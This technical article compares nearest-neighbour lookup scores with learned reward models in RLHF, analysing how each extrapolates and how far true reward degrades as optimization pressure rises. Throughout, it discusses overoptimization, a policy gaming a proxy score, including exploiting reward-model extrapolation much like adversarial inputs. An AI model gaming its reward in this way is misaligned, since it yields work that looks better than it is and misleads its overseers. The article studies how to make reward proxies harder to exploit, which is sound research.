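# Nearest-neighbour preference scores and learned reward models under optimization pressure

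## What are the two kinds of score, and what is optimization pressure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, and train the model towards answers people would prefer. People cannot judge every answer during training, so a numerical score is used in place of their judgments. That score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network fitted to the recorded preferences.

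A simpler way to score a new answer is to find the stored, already judged answers it most resembles and give it a score like theirs. It is an open question which of the two scores stays closer to a person's real preferences once a model is trained hard to raise the score.

Suppose one rater reads a prompt and two responses, picks the better response, and repeats this a few hundred or a few thousand times. The *policy* is the model we train to produce responses. The *true reward* of a response is how good this rater judges it to be, which we can observe only by asking the rater. The *proxy score* is the number that training raises, whether it comes from a nearest-neighbour lookup or a reward model.

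### Scoring by lookup

The first component is an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector of at least a few hundred numbers, called the text's *embedding*. A good encoder places texts with similar content close together. The encoder processes each judged response together with its prompt, because the quality of an answer such as "yes" depends on the question.

Each judged response then needs a label. The obvious choice is the share of its comparisons that it won, so a response that won three out of four gets 0.75. The prompt, the response and the label together make a *stored case*.

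To score a new response, embed it, find the $k$ stored cases nearest to it, and average their labels, with more weight on the closer ones:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(x,y)} w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_{i\in N_k(x,y)} w_i}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $N_k(x,y)$ the set of $k$ nearest stored cases, $\ell_i$ the label of case $i$, and $w_i$ a weight that grows with similarity. This is the *lookup score*, which statisticians call k-nearest-neighbour Nadaraya-Watson regression. With equal weights, it is the plain average of the $k$ labels. *Models Parametric Analysis via Adaptive Kernel Learning* (Norkin and Pichler, 2025) writes the formula with a general weighting function, or kernel, whose width sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

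Suppose $k=3$, and the three nearest cases have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the new response and labels of 1, 0.5 and 0. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way.) With the similarities themselves as weights, the score is

$$\frac{0.9\times 1+0.8\times 0.5+0.6\times 0}{0.9+0.8+0.6}=\frac{1.3}{2.3}\approx 0.57.$$

That is barely different from the unweighted average of 0.5, because cosine weights vary little from case to case. A narrow bell-shaped kernel on the same three cases can push the score above 0.8, because it gives nearly all the weight to the closest one. So "the lookup score" is a family of scores that can give the same response quite different values.

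As long as the weights are not negative, the score stays between the lowest and highest labels among the neighbours. Norkin and Pichler note that the function may be discontinuous even when the kernel is smooth, because a small change in the input can swap one neighbour for another.

The labels are crude. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that raters typically see each response only once, so the share of comparisons it wins is either 0 or 1. That share also depends on the opponent, so a mediocre response can get a perfect label because it was compared with a very bad one. Averaging over neighbours smooths out some of this noise if there are enough neighbours nearby.

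Do, Tran and colleagues (2025) built a score of this type for language models in *Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control*, using an off-the-shelf sentence encoder and the same cosine-weighted average as above. Their system differs from the one-rater picture in three ways. The stored values came from at most 1,000 queries to an existing reward model, used in place of the expert. The memory also held unfinished responses, so that the score could steer the text as the model generated it. When the memory did not clearly separate the two best candidate continuations, the system used the language model's own probabilities instead.

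### Looking up whole pairs

The rater only chose between pairs of responses and never gave labels, so one option is to skip labels and look up comparisons directly. Given two new responses A and B, this method finds the most similar past comparisons and predicts the choice that the rater made in them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) includes a similar method. It retrieves the user's three past comparisons whose prompts are most similar to the new prompt and gives them to a language model, which predicts the user's choice.

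Each pair of new responses has its own nearest comparisons, so the resulting preferences can be inconsistent. The nearest comparisons for A against B may be ones where the rater rewarded accuracy, while those for B against C are about brevity and those for C against A are about tone. The result can easily be A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single score can reproduce this, since it would need $s(A)>s(B)>s(C)>s(A)$.

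Cycles can come from the preferences themselves as well as from the lookup. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) models choice as a majority vote over several separate scales, and three scales are enough to produce arbitrarily strong cycles. For example, a rater might prefer whichever response wins on two out of three criteria. A single score per response cannot represent cyclic preferences. In a simulation in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023), a network that compares items by the difference of their scores dropped to about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, when only the cyclic part of the preferences remained. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that adding more scales inside the reward model does not help if the final comparison still uses a single score for each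 response.

It is much less clear how often real raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous language models, and found more cyclic structure than any single score plus sampling noise would produce (p = 0.008). But this is weak evidence about any one rater, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling can create cycles even when every voter is consistent.

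Pair lookup also takes more evaluations. Ranking 16 candidates takes 120 if every pair is compared, but only 16 if each candidate gets its own score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this quadratic growth with a trained model that represents cycles through a special product of embeddings, but its output is still a preference between two responses. Averaging a response's predicted wins over a fixed panel of opponents gives a single number but hides the cycles. Most training methods maximize a single number, so the lookup alternative to a reward model is the score for individual responses.

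### The learned reward model

A *learned reward model* is a function $r_\theta(x,y)$ with trained parameters $\theta$ that maps a prompt and a response to a score. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

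$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that the first response wins about 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training minimizes the following loss over all recorded comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one that the rater rejected:

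$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. The loss never reaches zero, so widening a correct gap always reduces it further, and the formula sets no upper limit on the scores. Practitioners limit this in other ways. According to Lambert, the most common is to go through the data only once, while *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) adds a penalty on the size of the parameters.

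For a single rater, the probability has to describe the rater's own inconsistency. This differs slightly from the usual reading, which Sun and colleagues spell out, where every response has a fixed value and the randomness comes from drawing annotators with different biases.

Instead of training a parametric model, one could fit a separate Bradley-Terry score for each response and keep the scores in a table. This works well for ranking chatbots, where Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. Preference data for training often has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, which is far too few to estimate $N$ separate scores, and a response that nobody has judged has no entry in the table. Sun and colleagues therefore make the score a function of the embedding, so that every comparison helps determine the score of every response.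 The lookup score solves the same problem by using preference data from neighbouring responses.

The two scores differ when a new response combines features that appear only separately in the record. Suppose the rater tends to like short answers and answers with sources, and the record holds short answers without sources and long answers with them, all with labels around 0.6. A short answer with sources sits between the two groups, so the lookup score gives it about 0.6. A reward model that is linear in those features adds the two advantages and scores the new answer above everything in the record. If the rater does like the combination, the reward model is right and the lookup score is too low. The same arithmetic can also lead a reward model to extrapolate a trend well past the data that supported it.

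Both scores usually use the same kind of representation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, the reward model began as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* puts a small network on top of the last-layer embedding of Gemini Nano, a compact Google model. A nearest-neighbour lookup could use the same vectors. A linear reward model's score changes only with movement along one direction in the embedding space, whereas a lookup's distances count every direction, including those that don't matter to the rater. If both scores use the same frozen encoder, each method gives identical scores to two responses with identical embeddings, even if the rater would judge them differently. In practice, developers often retrain the encoder along with the reward model, so differences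 between the two scores can easily come from differences between their encoders.

### Optimization pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how far the policy has moved from its starting point in search of a higher proxy score. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the optimized policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

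With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means the two policies behave identically, and large values mean the new policy mostly produces responses the old one rarely would.

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No parameters change, but the procedure behaves like a new policy, and researchers commonly give its divergence from the starting policy as $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

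| n | $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Pressure of this kind gets expensive quickly, since each further nat costs nearly three times as many samples.

The formula is an upper bound rather than an exact value, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way. Beirami and colleagues give a toy case with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As $n$ increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The formula is close for long texts, where the same response rarely comes up twice, but the derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score.

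That assumption matters for lookup because lookup scores can tie. If the labels are all 0 or 1, every response whose $k$ neighbours all have label 1 scores exactly 1, whatever the weights. Suppose one in twenty responses from the starting policy falls in that group. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the most it can do is draw every response from the group, so its divergence can never exceed $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats. The formula passes that limit at around $n=54$ and overstates the pressure from there on. So a coarse lookup score has a plateau at the top, and best-of-n can't raise the score any further once it gets there. This follows from the definitions, but they don't determine whether the responses on the plateau are any good.

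Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. The policy produces responses, the proxy score rates them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means more pressure.

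The range of the score matters here, whereas best-of-n depends only on the ranking. A lookup score lies between 0 and 1, so by the formula for the best policy, the divergence can be at most $1/\beta$ nats. This limit is a weak safeguard, because with $\beta=0.1$ it is 10 nats, the same as for best-of-60,000, and a developer can raise it by lowering $\beta$. A learned reward model has no fixed range, so the same $\beta$ can mean quite different pressure for the two scores.

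Even measured KL divergence is hard to compare across optimization methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress. Some of the divergence is unrelated to the score, so a fair test of nearest-neighbour lookup against a reward model would use the same optimization method for both.

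### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues use *overoptimization* to mean optimizing a proxy so far that the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. They could measure this because they replaced the human rater with a large, fixed "gold" reward model, which labelled the comparisons and could score any of the policy's responses. As optimization pressure grew, the gold score first rose and later declined.

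Overfitting is different from overoptimization. According to Lambert, an overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy score, which was never quite the goal. A lookup score with $k=1$ looks like an extreme case of overfitting because it reproduces every stored label perfectly, but we can't tell from that alone how well it holds up when a policy optimizes against it.

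A gap between the proxy and the true reward isn't always overoptimization. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking responses with a high proxy score then selects for noise as much as for quality, so on average only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true reward still goes up. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can never produce the decline they observed. A decline requires either less well-behaved noise or more systematic errors in the proxy, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the data.

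A lookup score might have an advantage here. A learned reward model can score a response higher than any the rater judged, and its error has no fixed limit. A lookup score is always an average of labels produced by the rater's choices, so if the labels and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, its error cannot exceed 1. An error of that size is still enough for overoptimization, because a policy could move from responses worth 0.6 to worthless ones that are close to cases with high labels. No published experiment appears to have plotted true reward against optimization pressure for both scores on the same set of choices, so the evidence has to come from theory and from experiments on related scores. The hypothesis is that a score that cannot extrapolate gives the policy less to exploit, so at equal pressure the true reward holds up better under lookup than under a learned reward model.

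## What does each score say about a response unlike any stored case?

Lookup extrapolates, because its formula gives a value for every response, however distant from the stored cases. The hypothesis that lookup gives a policy less to exploit depends on the premise that lookup cannot extrapolate, which is false if taken literally. With non-negative weights, however, the value never leaves the range of the stored labels. A learned reward model can leave that range, although it is less clear how often large ones do. The evidence on both kinds of score comes from theorems and from experiments on networks that researchers trained for other tasks.

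### Why an average stays in range

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this property in a different problem. Many of their algorithms estimate the future reward from each situation, fit a function to the estimates, use that function to compute new estimates, and repeat. With some kinds of function, the estimates grow without limit. Gordon (1995) proved in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* that a wide class of these methods converges with functions such as k-nearest-neighbour.

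Gordon called such functions "averagers". *Model-Based Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong and Stone, 2007) describes an averager as a rule that gives each new point a set of probabilities over the stored points and returns the average of the stored values, weighted by those probabilities. The lookup score fits this description, with the rater's labels as the stored values.

Lizotte, in *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation*, states the condition as a formula. Write the score at a point $z$ as a weighted sum of all the stored labels:

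$$s(z)=\sum_i m_i(z)\,\ell_i$$

An averager needs $m_i(z)\ge 0$ for every case and $\sum_i m_i(z)\le 1$. Gordon's original definition also allowed an added constant, which lookup does not use. The lookup weights sum to exactly 1, so the score stays within the range of the labels.

A straight line fitted by least squares is also a weighted sum of the labels. Lizotte points out that its weights sum to one as well, but that some of them may be negative. Suppose that responses differ only in how much detail they give, $z$, and that the stored cases lie at $z=0$, 1 and 2 with labels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The value of the fitted line at $z=6$ is

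$$-\tfrac{13}{6}\times 0.2+\tfrac{2}{6}\times 0.5+\tfrac{17}{6}\times 0.8=2.0.$$

The line gets to 2.0 by subtracting about twice the worst label and adding almost three times the best one.

Large weights also magnify mistakes in the labels. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 5.3, so if each label can be wrong by 0.1, label error alone can make the line wrong by as much as 0.53 at $z=6$. The same errors can move a lookup score by at most 0.1 at any distance, which is an advantage when the labels come from one rater who saw most responses only once.

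Gordon's theorem does not carry over to preference learning. The runaway growth it rules out comes from training a function on its own outputs, whereas developers usually fit a reward model to a fixed set of choices. Even in the original setting, Wiering found in *Convergence and Divergence in Standard and Averaging Reinforcement Learning* that averaging methods do not diverge but can converge to the wrong values. In a small regression example with 25 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lizotte got a root-mean-square error of 6.68 with least squares and 16.52 after forcing the fit to be an averager. That averager also had to be a cubic polynomial, so a nearest-neighbour lookup might well have done better.

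Weighting neighbours by cosine similarity is common, but it can break the condition. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a response unlike everything in the record can have neighbours with negative weights. If its two nearest cases have cosines of 0.10 and −0.05 and labels of 1 and 0 respectively, the weighted average is $0.10/0.05=2$, twice the highest possible label. Setting negative weights to zero or using a kernel that is always positive fixes this. Everything below assumes one of these fixes.

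### Lookup extrapolates as a constant

With $k=1$, the score is the same everywhere in a stored case's Voronoi cell, which is the set of points closer to that case than to any other. *Interpolation and Extrapolation* mentions the same rule in rainfall estimation, where each location gets the value from the nearest measuring site. In an unbounded space, cells at the edge of the data extend forever, so an edge case's label can apply to responses any distance beyond it.

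Using more neighbours or smoother weights does not make the score more conservative for unfamiliar responses. In the earlier example with $k=3$, a response with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to its nearest cases scored 0.57. A response with cosines of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.06 to the same cases would also score 0.57, although it hardly resembles any of them. Only the small size of the weights indicates that the response is unfamiliar, and the formula removes that information when it divides by their sum.

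A bell-shaped kernel has the same problem. With weights of $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance, the three cases on the detail scale have weights of $e^{-36}$, $e^{-25}$ and $e^{-16}$ at $z=6$, all below one in a million. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the closest case more than 99.9% of the total, so the score is 0.8, the same as with $k=1$.

Without the division, a kernel score does become cautious. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on the stored points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes once the input is far enough from every stored point. The distance needed can be quite small. With two classes, the kernel above, and bump heights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities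 are within 0.05 of one half at a distance of 2.2 or more.

A similarity-based score can return to a neutral value far from the data, but the usual lookup score does not, because it divides by the sum of the weights. A developer can add some caution by checking that sum before dividing. Jong and Stone's system does this, but when the sum is too small to give an estimate, it uses the best possible value instead, to encourage exploration.

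### Does a learned reward model follow the trend?

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the predictions start to follow a straight line almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Across networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions along directions leading away from the data. The networks therefore failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training range.

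Their theorem covers the narrower case of two-layer networks with unlimited width, trained with squared error in infinitesimally small steps. The slope of such a network's output approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, and its difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin.

Following a trend is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues also proved that if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction, the network learns the function everywhere, including far outside the data. The version of this result that needs the fewest examples requires $2d$ of them for $d$ input dimensions, placed in perpendicular directions and their opposites. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that is 2,000 examples. One rater could easily make that many choices, but they will not be arranged that way.

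Features in real data tend to occur together, which leaves some combinations missing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection where camels appear only in deserts. The record with only short answers without sources and long answers with them has the same kind of gap. It doesn't determine how much the rater cares about length and how much about sources, so a reward model's score for a short answer with sources depends partly on how the developer trained it. Optimization pressure can push a policy toward such combinations.

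Hein and colleagues showed that once an input is far enough along almost any direction, each class's score in a ReLU classifier changes linearly. The gaps between the scores keep growing, so the formula that turns scores into probabilities eventually gives one class a probability close to 100%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts score gaps into probabilities in much the same way, so a reward model that extrapolated linearly could predict, with near certainty, that the rater would prefer a response unlike anything the rater had seen. Hein and colleagues add that no method that uses only the classifier's output can detect these distant inputs.

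These results all concern fairly small networks. Xu and colleagues trained simple feedforward networks to make the predictions described above, and Hein and colleagues used the image classifiers LeNet and ResNet. The confidence theorem also applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that images can't. Embeddings often can't either. If every embedding has length 1, a linear reward model's score can't exceed the length of its weight vector plus its constant term, but this maximum can be far above the score of any response in the record.

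### Or does it drift towards a constant?

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite pattern in larger networks with high-dimensional inputs. They trained ResNet and VGG image networks and DistilBERT, a compact text model, on eight datasets, then tested them on shifted data such as corrupted photographs and sketches. They measured the shift by training a separate small classifier to tell the new data from the old. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the original network's predictions came to a constant.

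That constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. With squared error, the best such prediction is the average label, which would be 0.5 for the three stored cases on the detail scale. Some of the networks predicted rewards, though not preferences. They estimated the payoff from naming each class (+1 if correct, −4 if wrong) and from abstaining (0). Their predictions also drifted towards their constant.

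Kang and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift in two smaller sets of networks. Unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the main directions of the weight matrices, so the input's signal weakened in the later layers. The output then depended mostly on the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input and produced roughly the best constant prediction.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, it is not obvious what the constant would be. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score gaps, so any constant score gives the same loss, $\log 2$ or about 0.69. Unfamiliar responses might all get similar scores, but the loss does not determine whether those scores are above or below the scores of familiar responses. Kang and colleagues did not test this loss.

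In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that each pattern is correct in its own setting. A network's output cannot grow without limit if it is a probability, and normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, also limit its growth. The output does diverge in a network with low-dimensional inputs, no normalization and an unrestricted numerical output.

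Their own experiments used networks with one hidden layer, trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. In 14 of 15 runs, the outputs of networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in today's language models, grew without limit in both directions. At $x=200$, one of these networks returned about 1,100, where the correct answer was 40,000. The output of a network with sigmoid units, which each have a bounded output, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The true value at the edge of the data was 9, so a bounded learned function can still rise well above its training values before levelling off.

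A reward model built on a language model has features of both settings. Its inputs are high-dimensional and pass through normalization layers, but its output is a single number with no fixed range. All of these experiments used networks smaller than current reward models, so they don't settle which pattern is more common in models of that size.

Another reason not to rely on the drift towards a constant is that Kang and colleagues measured averages over whole test sets, while an optimized policy produces the responses with the highest scores. If 999 unfamiliar responses score about 0.5 and one scores 2, best-of-1,000 returns the one that scores 2. Kang and colleagues also report that the drift failed for adversarial inputs, which are constructed to mislead the network, and a policy trained against a reward model is in effect searching for such inputs.

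### A worked example

In the example with three stored cases on the detail scale, suppose that the rater likes more detail only up to $z=2$, and that the policy can produce any level of detail up to $z=6$. The true reward is $0.2+0.3z$ up to $z=2$ and then falls by 0.3 per unit.

| $z$ | True reward | Linear fit | 1-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
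| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Both scores match all the data. At $z=6$, the linear fit is wrong by 2.4 and lookup by 1.2. Lookup's error can exceed 1 here because the true reward falls below zero, outside the scale of the labels. The smaller error helps, but the slopes matter more. The linear fit keeps rising, so more optimization pressure always leads to more detail. Lookup is flat from $z=1.5$, halfway between the last two cases, so beyond that point it neither encourages nor penalizes adding more detail.

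How much a score shifts the policy depends on the KL penalty. Under the formula for the best policy with $\beta=0.1$, the linear fit multiplies the odds of $z=6$ relative to $z=2$ by $e^{(2.0-0.8)/0.1}=e^{12}$, or about 163,000. Lookup leaves those odds unchanged from the starting policy.

Where the policy ends up under lookup therefore depends on where it started. If it starts spread evenly from 0 to 6, its average true reward is initially 0.30. Strong selection on the lookup score leaves it spread evenly over the tied region from 1.5 to 6. The average lookup score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, while the average true reward falls to about 0.26, compared with a true reward of 0.8 at the best stored case. This is overoptimization, although much milder than under the linear fit, which drives the policy to $z=6$ and a true reward of −0.4.

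If the starting policy only produces responses with $z$ between 0 and 2, the linear fit does better. It selects responses near $z=2$, worth 0.8, while lookup gives the same score to everything from 1.5 to 2, so its selections average 0.725. The linear fit would also do better if the true reward kept rising beyond $z=2$. A policy at $z=6$ would then earn 2.0, and one spread over the responses that lookup scores equally would earn only about 1.3. Lookup does better in this example only because the trend reverses outside the data, in a region the policy can reach.

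Far from the data, a reward model that drifted towards its average label would do better than lookup. Its score would fall from 0.8 at $z=2$ towards 0.5. That is still too high at $z=6$, but low enough for the familiar responses to score higher. If the pattern in Kang and colleagues' experiments held for the responses that an optimized policy finds, it would be an argument for the reward model.

One extra case can change the result considerably. Suppose the rater also gave 0.2 to a response at $z=4$. Lookup now gives 0.2 to everything beyond $z=3$, and the average true reward in the top region rises to 0.675. The least-squares line through the four cases slopes slightly downwards, so optimizing against it would move the policy to $z=0$, where the true reward is only 0.2. A more flexible reward model could fit the peak, but lookup needs no retraining to use the new case.

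### What clipping leaves of the advantage

A developer can clip a learned score to the same range as lookup by replacing every value above a ceiling with the ceiling and every value below a floor with the floor. Clipping the linear fit to between 0.2 and 0.8 reduces its error at $z=6$ to 1.2, the same as lookup's. The tied region now runs from 2 to 6, and a policy spread evenly over it earns 0.20, slightly less than the 0.26 under lookup. If the policy stays between 0 and 2, the clipped fit still selects $z=2$ and earns 0.8. In this example, clipping removes most of lookup's advantage and keeps the linear fit's better ranking inside the data.

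In this example, best-of-n does not favour the most extreme response if the score is flat outside the data, as it is for both the nearest-neighbour score and a hard-clipped reward model. A bounded range is not enough. A sigmoid also keeps scores between 0 and 1, but it preserves their order, so best-of-n still picks $z=6$. The sigmoid does help with the KL penalty, where at $\beta=0.1$ it reduces the factor favouring $z=6$ over $z=2$ from 163,000 to about 7.

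Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero or unit, so their ceiling must be chosen with some care. One reasonable choice is the highest score the model gives to any stored response. The ceiling for lookup comes from the labels, so it doesn't have to be chosen.

With more than one feature, lookup keeps an advantage that clipping does not reproduce. Suppose that responses vary in detail and accuracy, and that four stored cases have these labels:

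| Detail | Accuracy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

A linear reward model fits the stored cases perfectly with 0.4 times detail plus 0.4 times accuracy. A response with a detail of 3 and an accuracy of −1 is long and less accurate than any stored case. Its linear score is $1.2-0.4=0.8$, equal to the best label, because the extra detail offsets the errors. Clipping at 0.8 doesn't change this score. Under lookup with $k=1$, the nearest case has a detail of 1 and an accuracy of 0, at a distance of 2.2, so the response scores only 0.4.

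This protection depends on the detailed but inaccurate case being stored. Without it, the nearest stored case is the one with detail and accuracy values of 1, at a distance of 2.8, and lookup also gives the long, inaccurate response a score of 0.8.

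## How well does lookup predict a rater's choices?

A score that is hard to exploit is of little use if it ranks ordinary responses badly, so lookup has to work under weak optimization pressure and with the few choices one rater can make. In the closest experiment, lookup beat several trained alternatives on average, but the labels came from a reward model rather than from people. There is less evidence about individual people, and it is less encouraging.

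### Lookup with 1,000 labels

Do and colleagues call their lookup system ALEC. A language model writes each response in chunks of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and proposes 15 candidates for each chunk. ALEC scores each candidate from its five nearest stored cases. If the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than 0.1 standard deviations of the scores, ALEC chooses it. Otherwise, ALEC chooses using the language model's own probabilities. If the 15 scores were normally distributed, the average lead would be about 0.5 standard deviations, so the lookup score would determine the choice for most chunks.

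The stored values come from an existing reward model, with a discount for unfinished responses. A response two chunks from its end gets 81% of its final reward. Each new case also shifts the values of similar stored cases towards its own value.

The main measure was win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model rated ALEC's response higher than the unaided language model's. Averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization, ALEC's win rate was 58.4% with Llama 2, 59.8% with Vicuna and 54.9% with Mistral. With the same limit of 1,000 labelled samples, the best trained rival on each model reached 52.2%, 50.9% and 50.6%. ARGS, the rival most like a learned reward model, trains a scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss. It was the best rival on Llama 2 but averaged below 50% on the other two models, so its guidance made their responses worse by this measure.

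The averages hide large differences between tasks, as the win rates for Vicuna show:

| Task | ALEC | Best trained rival on the task | Selection by the reward model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 73.4% | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Helpfulness | 54.4% | 53.6% | 88.0% |
| Summarization | 51.6% | 59.9% | 86.6% |

The last column shows what was possible without the limit on reward queries. ALEC achieved about two-thirds of that column's improvement over 50% on harmlessness, but only 12% on helpfulness and 4% on summarization. On summarization, at least one other trained method beat ALEC on all three models.

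Some of ALEC's advantage came from its sentence encoder and its adjustment of neighbouring values rather than from lookup itself. When Do and colleagues replaced the encoder with Llama 2's own embeddings, the average win rate on that model fell from 58.4% to 53.6%, only 1.4 points above ARGS. When they stored new cases without adjusting the neighbouring values, which is closer to the plain lookup score, the harmlessness win rate fell from 60.9% to 53.5%, about the same as the best rival's 53.4%.

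In one check, ALEC used the farthest stored cases instead of the nearest. Its win rate with Llama 2 still averaged 52.5%, matching the best of its trained rivals. Using the nearest cases clearly helped, since it gave 58.4%, but finding similar cases cannot explain all of the gain over 50%.

The number of neighbours, $k$, also mattered. With Vicuna, the helpfulness win rate was 43.4% with one neighbour, 44.4% with three and 54.4% with five. Harmlessness peaked at five neighbours and was about 8 points lower with ten. A single noisy neighbour evidently predicts poorly. A developer with only a few hundred choices might struggle to tell which $k$ is best.

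A reward model also gives richer labels than a rater who only picks the better of two responses. ALEC stored the model's numerical rewards, whereas ARGS learned only from comparisons, so ALEC's lead over ARGS could well be smaller with a real person. The reward models agreed with human choices on only 72% to 74% of test pairs. As a partial check, Do and colleagues had a separate language model, Command-R+, compare ALEC with three rivals on each task. ALEC won more often than it lost in all nine comparisons, but in eight of them a draw was the most common result.

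More optimization pressure helped throughout the tested range. With Vicuna, the harmlessness win rate rose steadily from 50% with one candidate per step to 73.4% with 15. In a separate plot for Llama 2, ALEC's win rate kept improving up to an estimated KL divergence of about 10 nats, although for ALEC that estimate is an upper bound. The score from the reward model, which served as the true reward, never started to fall, so the experiment doesn't show when lookup would begin to overoptimize or whether a learned reward model would do so sooner.

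### What tree-based reward models suggest

Decision trees offer some indirect evidence because, like nearest-neighbour lookup, they divide the embedding space into regions and give every response in a region the same score. LightGBM, a popular tree-based method, adds up the values from many small trees. Its score also stays constant far from the data. But because LightGBM adds values where lookup averages them, it can score a short answer with sources above everything in the record.

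Sun and colleagues trained LightGBM and small neural networks on fixed embeddings, with a gold reward model as the rater. LightGBM and some of the networks were classifiers that predicted from a single response whether it had won its comparison. The other networks were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each model then selected the response it scored highest out of 500, which is about 5.2 nats of optimization pressure, and the gold model scored that response.

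The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry networks, and this held as the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000. Wrong labels also affected the classifiers less, although the Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

This result is encouraging for lookup because the classifiers learned from the same win-or-lose labels that lookup stores. Ignoring the opponent seems to reduce accuracy less than one might expect, at least with thousands of comparisons. The result is weaker evidence for flat scores because the classifiers included neural networks as well as trees.

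Sun and colleagues also found that all the models improved when the comparisons were between responses to different prompts. The improvement was greatest when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. Lookup might improve too, since its label for a response depends on the responses it is compared with, but the experiment did not include lookup.

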